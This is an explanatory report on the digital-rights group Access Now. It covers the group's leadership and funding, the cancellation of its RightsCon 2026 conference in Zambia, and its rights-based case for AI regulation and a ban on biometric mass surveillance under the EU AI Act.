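# Access Now: its leadership and its advocacy on AI and human rights

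## Who founded Access Now and who leads it

Access Now is an international non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment as they apply to digital technology. It is based in New York and reports more than 130 staff on five continents. Four people founded it in 2009. Alejandro Mayoral Baños and Arzu Geybulla have run it as co-executive directors since January 2026. Its income in 2024 was $16.8 million, about half of it from governments. Access Now's *Combined Financial Statements* (2026) lists ten areas of work, including artificial intelligence, internet shutdowns, spyware, data protection and biometrics.

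### Founding and growth

Brett Solomon, Cameran Ashraf, Sina Rabbani and Kim Pham founded Access Now in 2009 to help Iranians whose government was blocking internet access and censoring what they could read and post. In June of that year, the authorities had declared President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad re-elected, and large crowds protested against a result they believed was fraudulent. Access Now began as an emergency team of technologists who helped Iranians get back online and communicate safely, and who passed on video footage from the country. It incorporated in California in July 2009. Many accounts name only Solomon and Ashraf as founders, and Access Now's own short history names only Solomon.

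Solomon was executive director for 15 years, during which he also sat on the board as its secretary. He came from a campaigning background. Access Now's *Brett Solomon (Archived Bio)* lists legal training and earlier work at Amnesty International Australia, Oxfam Australia and the online campaign groups GetUp and Avaaz.

The emergency team grew into the Digital Security Helpline, which opened to the public in 2013. Its staff give technical help around the clock, in nine languages, to activists, journalists and civil society organisations when someone attacks their website, infects their phone with spyware or tries to steal their passwords. In *A pathway forward for digital rights*, the memo he published on leaving, Solomon (2024) wrote that the helpline had worked on almost 20,000 requests by July 2024. He also wrote that the grants programme Access Now started in 2015 had given more than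 $9.7 million to at least 180 groups in 66 countries.

Access Now also tracks internet shutdowns through #KeepItOn, a coalition it formed with partners in 2016 that now has over 345 member organisations. The coalition counts deliberate disruptions that last longer than an hour, after checking them against news reports, government statements and traffic measurements. It had recorded at least 1,500 by mid-2024. Terry Fletcher and Andria Hayes-Birchler compared this count with expert assessments of internet censorship in 2020 and found that it contained fewer false alarms but missed more real shutdowns, so the totals are probably too low.

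The remaining activities are RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology that Access Now has run since 2011, and advocacy through policy papers, petitions, court interventions and direct work with legislators. The organisation's positions on AI are part of its advocacy, and so a fairly small part of its work.

### From one director to two

Solomon announced in February 2024 that he would step down, and left on 19 July. The chief operating officer, Joe Steele, served as interim executive director until Mayoral Baños took over on 1 October. A committee of staff members and the board's co-chairs had led the search, and Access Now (2024) reported that the board approved the appointment unanimously.

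Mayoral Baños is a Mixtec and mestizo immigrant from Mexico who lives in Canada. He studied computer science and then earned a doctorate in communication and culture. He founded the Indigenous Friends Association, a Canadian non-profit that works on Indigenous communities' access to digital technology. He already had ties to Access Now through RightsCon. *Meet Alejandro Mayoral Baños* (Gladstone, 2024) reports that he first attended in 2018 as an ordinary participant and later became a speaker, a member of the programme committee and a leader of its Indigenous working group.

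He ran the organisation alone for 15 months. Geybulla joined him in January 2026, and Access Now made the change public in late February.

Geybulla is an Azerbaijani journalist who has covered her country for Al Jazeera and other outlets and researched it for Human Rights Watch. In 2018 she founded Azerbaijan Internet Watch, which documents online censorship there. She has been unable to return home since 2014. In *Fighting for fragile freedoms, online and off*, Geybulla (2026) recalls that she and other Azerbaijani journalists and activists often turned to Access Now's helpline, and that this experience later led her to join the board.

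By July 2024 she was the board's co-chair, and she welcomed Mayoral Baños on its behalf. As co-chair she would have sat on the committee that chose him. The board has now given half of the top job to one of its leading members, and the 2026 announcement mentions no search like the one in 2024. The appointment is not improper in itself, and a director who already knows the organisation can start faster, but a board has to supervise the people it appoints, which is harder with a recent colleague.

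According to Access Now's *Strengthening the foundation* (2026), the board wanted more leadership capacity, a better balance between "strategic and organizational workloads", and more effort on programmes and fundraising. The announcement presented joint leadership as a response to shrinking funds and rising authoritarianism, and said that senior management fully supported it. Geybulla leads on "organizational impact", which means strengthening the programmes, but the announcement assigns no equivalent area to Mayoral Baños. He presumably keeps more of the administration, though Access Now has not said so. Access Now's page *Arzu Geybulla* still listed the two as joint leaders in late November 2026.

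### The money

The accounts support the board's worry about funds. In 2024 Access Now took in $16.8 million and spent $15.8 million, a surplus of about $1 million after a deficit of $2.9 million the year before. However, the entire surplus is money that donors have tied to particular purposes or later years. The reserves that the organisation can spend as it likes fell by $1.2 million to $3.7 million, less than three months of spending, after also falling in 2023. Cash dropped from $7.3 million to $4.9 million. Spending would also have been higher if there had been a RightsCon in 2024. Event costs were under $0.2 million that year, compared with $2.5 million in 2023, when the conference took place in Costa Rica.

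Government grants shrank from $10.4 million in 2023 to $8.3 million in 2024. Private contributions, mostly restricted ones, made up the difference.

Access Now's *Funding* page lists individual grants by donor and date. The largest totals from the 2025 entries are below.

| Funder | Listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sida (Sweden's aid agency) | $3.2 million |
| Open Society Foundations | $1.35 million |
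| Luminate Group | $1.3 million |
| Global Affairs Canada | $1.2 million |
| Danish foreign ministry | $1.2 million |
| Dutch foreign ministry | $0.9 million |
| German foreign office | $0.8 million |

Access Now passes part of the Swedish money on to smaller groups. Technology companies are lower down the list. Meta gave $340,000 in 2025 for the helpline, Apple $275,000, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services $50,000 each.

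Little of this funding is labeled for AI. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, gave Access Now about $94,000 in 2024 for work in Europe, and Luminate gave $50,000 in February 2026 for activities around an AI summit. Broader grants also pay for policy staff. The Ford Foundation approved $450,000 in April 2024, partly as core support for the international policy team.

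These sources raise a question about independence, since Access Now asks for tighter rules on companies that fund it and criticises governments that fund it. Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and Finland are all donors, and all had a vote on the EU's AI law. To protect its independence, Access Now refuses any money that might influence its priorities or policy positions. Its *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability* adds that it takes nothing from the US government, because such money could endanger the people it works with. The same document puts the corporate share of its funding between 2010 and 2021 at just under 17%, much of it sponsorship for RightsCon. Access Now enforces these rules on itself, so outsiders have to judge them by its conduct. They can do so using its published grant list, and its statements on the AI law show little deference to the governments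 that fund it.

### What the board decides

The board appoints the executive directors and oversees strategy and finances, but it does not set the operational programme or policy positions. Its members may hold personal views that differ from the organisation's, so a board member's statement about AI is not a statement by Access Now. This distinction matters for board member Bruce Schneier, a well-known American security expert who writes and speaks widely under his own name.

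Access Now's website lists four board members besides Schneier. According to the organisation's biographies, Abir Ghattas is chief information officer of Human Rights Watch, Stefánia Kapronczay is a lawyer who has led the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, and Yvette Alberdingk-Thijm is a former head of WITNESS, a group that uses video to document abuses. Alberdingk-Thijm is also president of Access Now Europe, the Belgian association through which the organisation works in Brussels and which shares board members with the American parent. The fourth, Aurelie Placais, runs the World Coalition Against the Death Penalty, is Access Now's treasurer and chairs its finance and audit committee. The website lists no board chair, a post that Geybulla shared before she moved to the staff.

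### Who speaks on AI

Policy analysts in Brussels write most of Access Now's positions on AI, rather than the board or the executive directors.

The most visible is Daniel Leufer, a senior policy analyst who trained as a philosopher and leads the organisation's policy on emerging technologies. He also belongs to an expert group on the future of AI at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that drafts common economic policy. Access Now's page *Daniel Leufer* lists seven texts on AI or facial recognition from April 2019 to February 2021. They already contain the main arguments of the later campaign: that voluntary ethics guidelines are too weak, that some uses need an outright ban, and that the EU should base regulation on rights, not risks. The last text appeared two months before the European Commission published its draft law.

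Fanny Hidvegi directed Access Now's European policy and advocacy until 2024. According to Access Now's *Fanny Hidvegi (Archived Bio)*, she was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Access Now was unhappy with the guidelines despite her place in the group. On 8 April 2019, the day they came out, it responded with *Laying down the law on AI*, which argued that human rights law has the means of enforcement that ethics lacks. The European AI Fund (later renamed the European AI & Society Fund) interviewed Hidvegi about the coming EU rules in *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*. Caterina Rodelli, who has spoken for the organisation as an EU policy analyst, has focused on AI in migration and border control.

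*Artificial Intelligence*, a collection on Access Now's website, contains both explanatory texts by its staff and joint statements, including one that the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition wrote for a Commission consultation. Because joint statements are compromises between many groups, they are weaker evidence of Access Now's own views.

Of Access Now's three permanent leaders, Solomon has said the most about AI in his own name. In a July 2024 memo, he said that AI might prove as transformative as the internet. He dismissed talk of ethics as insufficient and wrote, "We must constrain and control AI via the human rights framework." He gave two main reasons. First, AI models improve with more data, which pushes developers to collect as much as they can, while data protection law is based on collecting as little as possible. Second, automated systems repeat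 the biases in their data while their decisions look neutral. His examples included predictive policing, the screening of job applicants and facial recognition built on the assumption that there are only two genders. He also called for a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces because he thought no safeguard could make it acceptable. These positions match what his policy staff had been writing since 2019, and he thanked his colleagues for help with the memo.

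Mayoral Baños has been more general. His January 2025 essay, *Tackling the "black snakes" undermining digital rights worldwide*, uses an image from Lakota and Dakota prophecy to describe six threats to the digital rights movement, the fifth of which is AI. He acknowledged that AI offers opportunities but warned that without "rights-based oversight" it can entrench bias, enable mass surveillance and make critical decisions that nobody can examine or challenge. He also mentioned the use of AI to choose targets for airstrikes in Gaza and the power and water that generative systems consume, but he named no law and proposed no specific ban.

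Geybulla's essay of March 2026 does not mention AI. She wrote about governments with increasingly sophisticated tools of repression and technology companies with growing power over information, and AI would fit easily under either topic. The essay is mainly a personal introduction, so the omission doesn't mean much. Still, Leufer and his colleagues are a better source than the two directors for Access Now's position on a particular clause of AI law.

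The law they have written about most is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its provisions taking effect in stages. The Act bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets conditions for a longer list of "high-risk" systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for instance, has to manage the software's risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate obligations. Most other AI systems face few or no new requirements.

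## RightsCon: how the conference works and why the 2026 meeting was cancelled

Access Now runs RightsCon, a meeting of about four days for activists, officials, researchers and company staff. It started in October 2011 as the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference, and the 2025 meeting in Taipei was the 13th. The next was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia, on 5 May 2026, but Zambia's government halted it a week beforehand. Access Now blames pressure from China.

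### Choosing a host and a programme

Until 2018, RightsCon alternated between Silicon Valley and other parts of the world. After the 2016 US presidential election, the organisers decided to stay away from Silicon Valley and hold the conference in a new region each time. Access Now's *Report Back on RightsCon Community Calls* describes how they pick a country. They start with a region that has not hosted recently and usually shortlist no more than five countries. They compare these on election cycles, geopolitical tensions, civic freedoms, the government's attitude, the safety of marginalised groups, the venue, travel costs and visas. They then visit the top two.

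RightsCon takes its sessions from public proposals. For Lusaka, anyone could submit one between 1 August and 12 September 2025, and a committee of outside academics, lawyers and campaigners reviewed them. According to Access Now's *RightsCon program*, a session should be relevant, actionable, original, diverse and participatory, and the organisers also consider gender and region. The formats range from public discussions to private meetings for invited participants. Access Now cut the programme by almost 15% for Taipei, to 543 sessions, but 28% of the participants it surveyed afterwards still found it overwhelming.

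### Who attends and who pays

Anyone can register, but Access Now can exclude people who threaten others or act against its values. By Access Now's count, 56% of participants in Taipei were from civil society, 11% were academics, 7% were company staff and 5% were government officials.

Foundations, governments, companies and individuals fund the conference, as do participants who buy tickets. Access Now's *RightsCon 2026 Sponsor Pack* (2025) mentions waived ticket fees for 90% of participants, so ticket sales probably cover little of the cost. A fund for people who could not otherwise take part paid out about $217,000 to 126 participants in 2025. Sponsors have included Google, Microsoft, Netflix and Cisco. They get free tickets, a booth and their logo on display, and the larger ones get private meeting rooms. However, Access Now's *RightsCon Funding Policy* rules out guaranteeing a speaking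 slot in return for sponsorship. Money left over from the conference goes to Access Now's other work.

Critics have objected to the corporate money for years. In 2015 the software developer Aral Balkan argued that sponsorship always influences an event, and compared Facebook and Google at a privacy conference to Marlboro at a conference on lung cancer. He was mainly criticizing a meeting in Amsterdam, but he pointed out that RightsCon took money from the same companies. Solomon told Motherboard that the companies had to attend so that their lawyers and engineers could hear from the people their decisions affected, such as LGBT activists from Uganda. He added that Access Now would never have considered Palantir as a sponsor. Palantir, a data analysis company that supplies the CIA, had sponsored the Amsterdam meeting.

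The complaint came up again ten years later in *RightsCon 2025 in Taipei* (2025), where the German branch of the Open Knowledge Foundation described RightsCon as mainly a space for activists and researchers, but also as a place where technology corporations can present themselves favourably. Access Now acknowledged after Taipei that participants had asked "tough questions" about who deserves a platform, and said it would keep bringing the different sectors together. Access Now's rules only partly address Balkan's complaint. A company cannot buy a place on the programme, but it can buy introductions and private meetings with some of its critics, which presumably benefit the company.

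The choice of host has also made it hard for some people to attend. Visa problems kept more than 300 people from travelling to the 2023 meeting in Costa Rica, Context reported. One was Obioma Adesewa Okonkwo, a Nigerian lawyer who was due to speak and had applied for a visa several months ahead. Access Now apologised that August in *An open letter to the RightsCon community about RightsCon Costa Rica* (2023). It also promised to hold a meeting in Africa. For the Taipei meeting, it worked with Taiwan's government to help 362 people get electronic visas.

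### Growth in attendance

| Year | Place | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Silicon Valley | 400+ | In person |
| 2018 | Toronto | 2,500+ | In person |
| 2021 | – | 9,200+ | Online |
| 2022 | – | 9,300+ | Online |
| 2023 | San José, Costa Rica | 8,300+ | Both |
| 2025 | Taipei | 5,689 | Both |

These totals are not directly comparable, because someone who joins online needs no visa, flight or hotel and may watch only one session. In Taipei, 3,249 people registered to attend in person and 2,440 online, from 154 countries. The total was about a third lower than in 2023 because online participation more than halved, which Access Now attributed to "online fatigue". In-person attendance rose by 13% to a record. The number of people who travel to RightsCon has grown fairly slowly since Toronto, and the pandemic caused the jump to 9,000.

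### The Toronto Declaration and AI

Groups use RightsCon to launch joint positions, though the conference has no power to make policy. The best example on AI is the Toronto Declaration, which Access Now and Amnesty International drafted with a small group of academics and other campaigners and launched at the 2018 meeting. It deals with equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For example, a system trained on an employer's past hiring decisions could learn to reject the kinds of people the employer used to reject.

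The declaration applies existing human rights law to this problem. It asks states to look for discrimination before and while they use machine learning, disclose where they use it, allow independent oversight and hold companies to account. In high-risk settings, states should not use systems that nobody can properly examine. Companies should identify discriminatory effects, act to prevent them and publish what they have done. People harmed by a system should have an effective remedy.

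The declaration is not binding. Access Now still lists it among RightsCon's achievements, but names no law or company policy that resulted from it. Its influence is easier to see in Access Now's own work, such as the group's April 2019 criticism of the EU's ethics guidelines, which also relied on human rights law. A coalition against biometric surveillance also grew out of a problem-solving session at RightsCon's 2020 online meeting. Another 25 organisations and over 500 individuals joined it at the 2021 meeting.

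Much of the discussion of AI in Taipei was about who controls it. Participants warned that a few companies own most of the infrastructure, which weakens other countries' control over their own technology. reframe[Tech], a project of Germany's Bertelsmann foundation, hosted a panel on publicly run alternatives. Other sessions covered AI's environmental harm and worker training, and one followed up on that year's AI Action Summit in France. Access Now's summary of these discussions lists concerns and calls for action but includes no agreed text like the one from Toronto.

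### How the Lusaka meeting collapsed

Zambia looked like a good solution to the visa problem because citizens of 167 countries could enter without a visa and others could apply online. In *Join us for RightsCon 2026 in Lusaka, Zambia!* (2025), Access Now praised the country's "stable political context" and record on civic freedoms, but admitted that it had considerable human rights problems. The praise was generous, given that the watchdog Freedom House rates Zambia's internet only "partly free" and the government has imprisoned people for criticising it online, as Hendrix (2026) noted in *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires 'Full Alignment' With 'National Values'*.

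Access Now's staff visited three times from 2024, signed an agreement with the Ministry of Technology and Science and regularly briefed officials. The government endorsed the conference in a press release on 26 April 2026.

The next day, according to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), someone at the ministry phoned to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese activists planned to attend in person. China claims Taiwan as its territory. Access Now alerted its Taiwanese participants. The Open Culture Foundation, its local partner in Taipei, told WIRED (2026) that it had received the warning and an instruction to pause its travel plans. Soon after the call, Access Now heard that immigration officers were telling arriving participants that RightsCon would not take place.

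On 28 April a senior ministry official told Access Now informally that the government would cancel or postpone RightsCon, but he could not clearly explain who had decided this or why. State media announced a postponement at 9:33 that evening. The technology minister, Felix Mutati, said that some speakers and participants still needed "administrative and security clearances". The government also wanted the event to comply with "diplomatic protocols", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights*.

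The ministry invited Access Now to a meeting on the morning of 29 April, but it never took place. Later that day the information ministry gave a different reason, saying the government needed "comprehensive disclosure" about the programme's topics. The technology ministry repeated this in a letter sent over WhatsApp, its first formal notice to the organisers, and added that the event had to align fully with Zambia's "national values". Access Now told participants not to travel and announced that the conference would not go ahead.

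Access Now says several people told it informally about the government's conditions for saving the conference. It would have to moderate certain topics and exclude "communities at risk", including the Taiwanese, both in Lusaka and online. Access Now refused because this contradicted the purpose of RightsCon and because it no longer trusted the government to negotiate in good faith. It also considered a real postponement impossible, since a meeting of this size takes more than a year to plan.

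### How strong is the evidence against China?

Much of the evidence of Chinese pressure comes from Access Now's account of private conversations, but there is some independent support. On 30 April, a day before Access Now made its accusation, the Zambian news site News Diggers! cited "well-placed sources" who said the government had stopped the event because Taiwanese delegates might criticise China in a venue that China had paid for. A worker at another human rights group told WIRED that a funder had described days of Chinese pressure over the Taiwanese delegation. Both reports rely on unnamed people, and neither cites a document or an official who publicly confirmed the pressure.

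China had leverage over Zambia. It is the country's largest creditor, and it gave $30 million for the conference centre where RightsCon was to take place. On 23 April, a Chinese state-owned company signed a $1.5 billion deal to expand Zambia's power capacity. China also had reasons to dislike the programme, which included panels on Chinese cyberattacks, disinformation in Africa and the export of surveillance technology.

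The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters (Satter, 2026) or WIRED. The Zambian government did not answer Hendrix's questions. Taiwan's foreign ministry treated China's responsibility as settled and condemned Beijing (Taipei Times, 2026).

Zambia's official reasons are not convincing. The government had worked with the organisers for many months, and Access Now says officials already had the programme information they requested again on 28 April. Security clearance might explain a delay at the border, but not a demand to keep Taiwanese people out of online sessions. Chinese pressure is the best explanation for the sudden reversal, though probably not a complete one.

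Zambia was due to hold a general election on 13 August. Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia's Decision* argued that the country's democratic decline may have contributed to the cancellation, and Heard (2026), in *RightsCon*, also connected it to politics before the vote. The conference's local partner, Bloggers of Zambia, had criticised two new laws that legal experts feared would increase surveillance and restrict speech. The government might therefore have welcomed a reason to keep thousands of activists and journalists away. This would also fit the demand to moderate topics, which went beyond Taiwan.

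Access Now called the episode "transnational repression". Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) rejected that label, which it normally uses when governments pursue their exiles and diasporas. But it agreed that the cancellation was an attack on international civil society and would discourage free expression.

Access Now may have had reason to expect Chinese pressure. Geopolitical tension was one of its own criteria for choosing a host, and it was bringing Taiwanese participants to a Chinese-funded building a year after meeting in Taipei. Geybulla told WIRED that the organisation assesses the risks of every location but had never recorded overt Chinese pressure on RightsCon before. Digital Rights Watch's *State interference and censorship at RightsCon 2026* (2026) concluded that the conference cannot reliably take place where China has a lot of leverage. Avoiding those places would rule out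 many of the countries that African participants can enter easily, so the organisers may have to choose between political safety and access for those participants.

### What replaced it

About 100 people who had already travelled met informally in Lusaka, according to the Oversight Board's *RightsCon Was Canceled, But There Was Still A Lot To Learn*. Access Now decided against moving everything online at once because it could not transfer the more than 550 sessions in a few days. Instead, it asked participants what to do next and received 1,408 replies (Access Now, 2026). Of those who replied, 53% reported a financial loss, most often between $1,000 and $5,000. Smaller groups also lost a rare chance to meet funders, as *RightsCon's Cancellation Signals a Growing Threat to Human Rights and Digital Freedoms* (Sinha and Dayal, 2026) points out.

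Only 13% of respondents wanted to wait until 2027, while 58% said they would attend a rescheduled 2026 meeting in person if they could. For the longer term, 37% thought meeting every year was more important, 12% thought rotating between regions was, and the rest valued both equally. People who answer such a survey are probably more attached to RightsCon than the average participant.

Access Now judged that it could not organise another in-person meeting safely and accessibly within the year. On 7 July it announced *RightsCon Continues* (2026), a series of smaller activities supported by the Internet Society and Sida. The main one was a 24-hour online summit on 22–23 September, where participants could pay any amount or nothing. The organisers planned 50 to 65 sessions drawn from the Lusaka programme, on themes such as resilience and movement building. They also arranged to appear at other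 groups' events, including MozFest in Barcelona in October, for a session on AI and digital security, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi in December.

Access Now (2026) wrote its page about the series before MozFest opened in late October. The page gives no turnout figure for the online summit. It mentions a RightsCon in 2027 but gives no place or date.

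## The case for regulating AI by rights and banning biometric mass surveillance

Access Now's policy staff made their case in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* in February 2021, while the European Commission was drafting the AI Act. Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) objected to the Commission's plan to sort AI systems by how dangerous they seemed and strictly regulate only the dangerous ones. Estelle Massé led Access Now's work on data protection.

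### The argument of 2021

Hidvegi and colleagues accept that risk assessment is useful when a company examines dangers to its own operations. A bank, for example, can decide how much fraud to tolerate because it bears the loss. With AI, a company would be weighing its own operational risks against other people's fundamental rights, which they consider a basic misunderstanding of what rights are. In their view, nobody may trade rights against commercial interests, and a company must respect those rights even when the risk is low.

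They also think companies are bad judges of risk, because a company that understates it can sell its product sooner and with fewer obligations.

Systems can also be put in the wrong category. Under the Commission's 2020 plan, a system would normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. Other systems would escape proper scrutiny, even though some that look harmless can do damage. The paper gives the example of software that guesses people's gender from their faces. It systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people, though many people consider it trivial.

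Finally, they argue that nobody can make certain uses of AI safe. One is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing bodily features such as the face or gait with a database. Others are automated gender detection and other attempts to predict behaviour. Calling such uses "high-risk" suggests that the right safeguards would lower the risk, and they deny that safeguards would do so.

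Access Now's alternative has two parts. First, every AI system, public or private, would need a human rights impact assessment before anyone used it and regularly afterwards. The developer or the organisation using the system would have to show that it does not violate rights, and independent experts and regulators would do the assessing to avoid a conflict of interest. Second, uses that nobody can make safe would be banned outright. Access Now had already called for these bans, or "red lines", with 61 other European organisations.

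### Is data protection law a good model?

Hidvegi and colleagues took as their model the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people rights over their data, such as the right to see what a company holds about them, and requires organisations to protect those rights. It mentions risk in some places, such as the rules on data breaches. Industry groups had described the whole law as risk-based. In response, Hidvegi and colleagues cited a statement by the EU's data protection authorities that people keep their rights "regardless of the level of the risks".

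In their law review article *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) extended the comparison to the finished AI Act. They concluded that the Act had moved away from the GDPR's approach and therefore protects human rights less effectively. They also warned that other countries were likely to copy the Act, as they have copied earlier EU laws.

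Legal scholars disagree about the roles of rights and risk in the GDPR. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, call the risk-based approach "a pillar of EU data protection law", because organisations have to adapt their precautions to the risk. *The Illusion of Rights* (2025) concludes that the EU's digital rules, including the GDPR, are not meaningfully rights-based. The data protection authorities' statement points to a mixture of the two approaches. A village sports club and a hospital must respect the same rights, but the club can take simpler precautions. This supports Access Now's claim that low risk should not mean fewer rights, but not the idea that a law can do without grading risks.

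### Can rights be weighed?

The premise that nobody may weigh rights against other interests is too strong, because most rights are not absolute. A few are, such as the right not to be tortured, but privacy, free expression and free assembly, which matter most in disputes about AI, are not. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets lawmakers limit these rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the core of the right intact. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so some of the company interests that Access Now wants to exclude from the weighing are themselves rights.

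Even a ban must be weighed against the rights it restricts. In July 2026 the EU outlawed AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defends the ban as a proportionate restriction on free expression and the freedom to do business.

The premise is more convincing in a narrower form, which is that a legislature or a court should do the weighing rather than the company that profits from the result. The AI Act leaves much of this weighing to companies. Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a risk management process until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" (text with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Regulators can check the paperwork, but an analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) found that the Act's strictest duties are the ones an auditor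 can check off a list, such as documentation and registration, even though the Act's stated aim is to protect rights.

### The cost of assessing everything

A rule for all applications in all domains would also cover spam filters, spelling checkers and video game opponents. Small developers would have to prove a negative before releasing anything, and trivial software would take up time that experts could have spent on systems for detecting welfare fraud.

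Access Now partly answers this by accepting that a risk assessment could follow the impact assessment and determine its consequences. A harmless system would then face few further duties, but the first assessment would still be a burden. A quick screening would reduce that burden, but screening for likely and serious harm is already a form of risk assessment.

The best published defence of the opposite approach is *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Martin Ebers. Ebers argues that risk-based regulation is right for AI because it avoids over-regulation and keeps the law proportionate. He objects that the Act does not follow this approach consistently, and he wants the EU to correct this through guidelines, technical standards and secondary legislation. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported the paper, which Ebers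 describes as independent research. *Balancing AI Innovation and Regulation*, published on the association's own blog, Project DISCO, similarly warns against one-size-fits-all rules.

Access Now would reply that proportionate rules depend on an honest and accurate estimate of risk, and that companies have reasons not to provide one. This is a good argument for outside assessors, but a weaker one for assessing every system.

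Other scholars doubt that the two approaches are opposites. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that rights serve as legal thresholds and trigger procedures within the risk-based Act. The bans illustrate this. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) classify the banned practices as "unacceptable risk" but describe them as violating fundamental rights by their nature, which is close to Access Now's definition of a red line. The final Act also has more bans than the Commission first proposed. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) names Access Now among the groups that played an important role in protecting rights during the negotiations, though nobody can separate its influence from that of its allies.

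Access Now got much less on impact assessments. The Act requires them only for some high-risk systems, mainly those that public bodies use, and the organization using the system carries out the assessment.

### Leaving the Partnership on AI

Access Now had also tried working with companies directly. In 2019 it joined the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had set up in 2016. The partnership brings firms, researchers and civil society organisations together to agree on good practice. Access Now hoped to contribute to evidence-based policies and to mechanisms for holding developers to account.

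Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It added that the members' views were so far apart that their joint publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted impact assessments and red lines, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it recognised that the Partnership would never adopt these positions.

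The complaint about corporate attitudes is one former member's impression after about a year, which is a short time to change large companies. The other reason is harder to dispute, because a body that needed agreement from companies selling facial recognition was unlikely to recommend banning it.

### What the 2021 letter asked for

Facial recognition can verify one person's identity or search for people in a crowd. When someone unlocks a phone, the software checks whether their face matches one stored template. The owner has chosen to use it, and the template can stay on the device. When police search a crowd, the software compares every passing face with a list of wanted people. Nobody in the crowd has agreed to this, and even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one passer-by in a thousand, a station with 50,000 daily passengers would have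 about 50 false alarms a day.

In June 2021 Access Now, Amnesty International, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Human Rights Watch, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC co-wrote and published an open letter against biometric mass surveillance. Amnesty International said that more than 170 organisations backed the letter and that it was meant to move campaigners from demanding a temporary halt to demanding a permanent ban.

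Statewatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021) gives the letter's full text. The signatories wanted governments and companies to stop using facial and other remote biometric recognition for surveillance in any place open to the public, including parks, stations, stadiums and shops. They wanted the ban to cover software said to detect emotions or gender, which they considered scientifically unsound. They also wanted courts to reject the results as evidence in criminal cases, governments to stop funding the technology, and people it had harmed to receive compensation. They did not seek to ban the use of biometrics to unlock phones, but warned that large central databases built for identity checks could later be used for surveillance.

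Many systems make more mistakes with darker-skinned people, and the signatories pointed to wrongful arrests in the United States, Argentina and Brazil. But they argued that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because a system that recognised everyone correctly would be even more effective for surveillance. They thought legal safeguards would fail too, because authorities tend to find new uses for equipment they already have, and because people may avoid a protest if they merely suspect that cameras can identify them.

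The last reason is the strongest because it applies even if the police obey every rule. The wrongful arrests and the abuses in other countries show that the danger is real, but not that strict judicial control must fail in every country. The signatories also claimed that the harm to rights will "always" vastly outweigh any gain in security, but gave no figures for either. That is a judgement about proportionality, which Access Now had rejected in principle four months earlier as a way to decide such questions.

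### What the AI Act bans and allows

The campaign came close to winning part of this. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live biometric surveillance in public. Its text still let police search recordings for serious crimes with a court's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*, and the member states wanted wider police powers. The compromise reached that December dropped the full ban.

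| Use | 2021 letter | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Police search a live crowd | Ban | Ban with three exceptions |
| Police search recordings | Ban | Legal in connection with a particular case |
| A shop compares customers with a watchlist | Ban | No ban in Article 5, but data protection law applies |
| Software infers emotions | Ban on its use for surveillance in public | Ban only at work and in education |
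| Software infers gender from faces | Ban on its use for surveillance in public | No ban |

Under Article 5, police may use live identification in public for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

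The Act does not itself authorise any of this. Each country has to pass its own law first, and may allow fewer purposes or none.

The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not monitor whether its staff sound cheerful, but a system that detects a pilot's fatigue, if it counts as emotion recognition at all, could rely on the safety exception. Elsewhere the technology stays legal, subject to other rules. The ban therefore doesn't stop border guards from using experimental "lie detectors" on travellers, a practice Hidvegi and colleagues had criticised in 2021. This is hard to justify if the objection is that the software doesn't work, because a false reading at a border can do more damage than one in an office.

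### An example: a suspect at a station

Suppose police expect a man wanted for armed robbery to pass through a railway station this afternoon. They want to use the station's cameras to search for his face.

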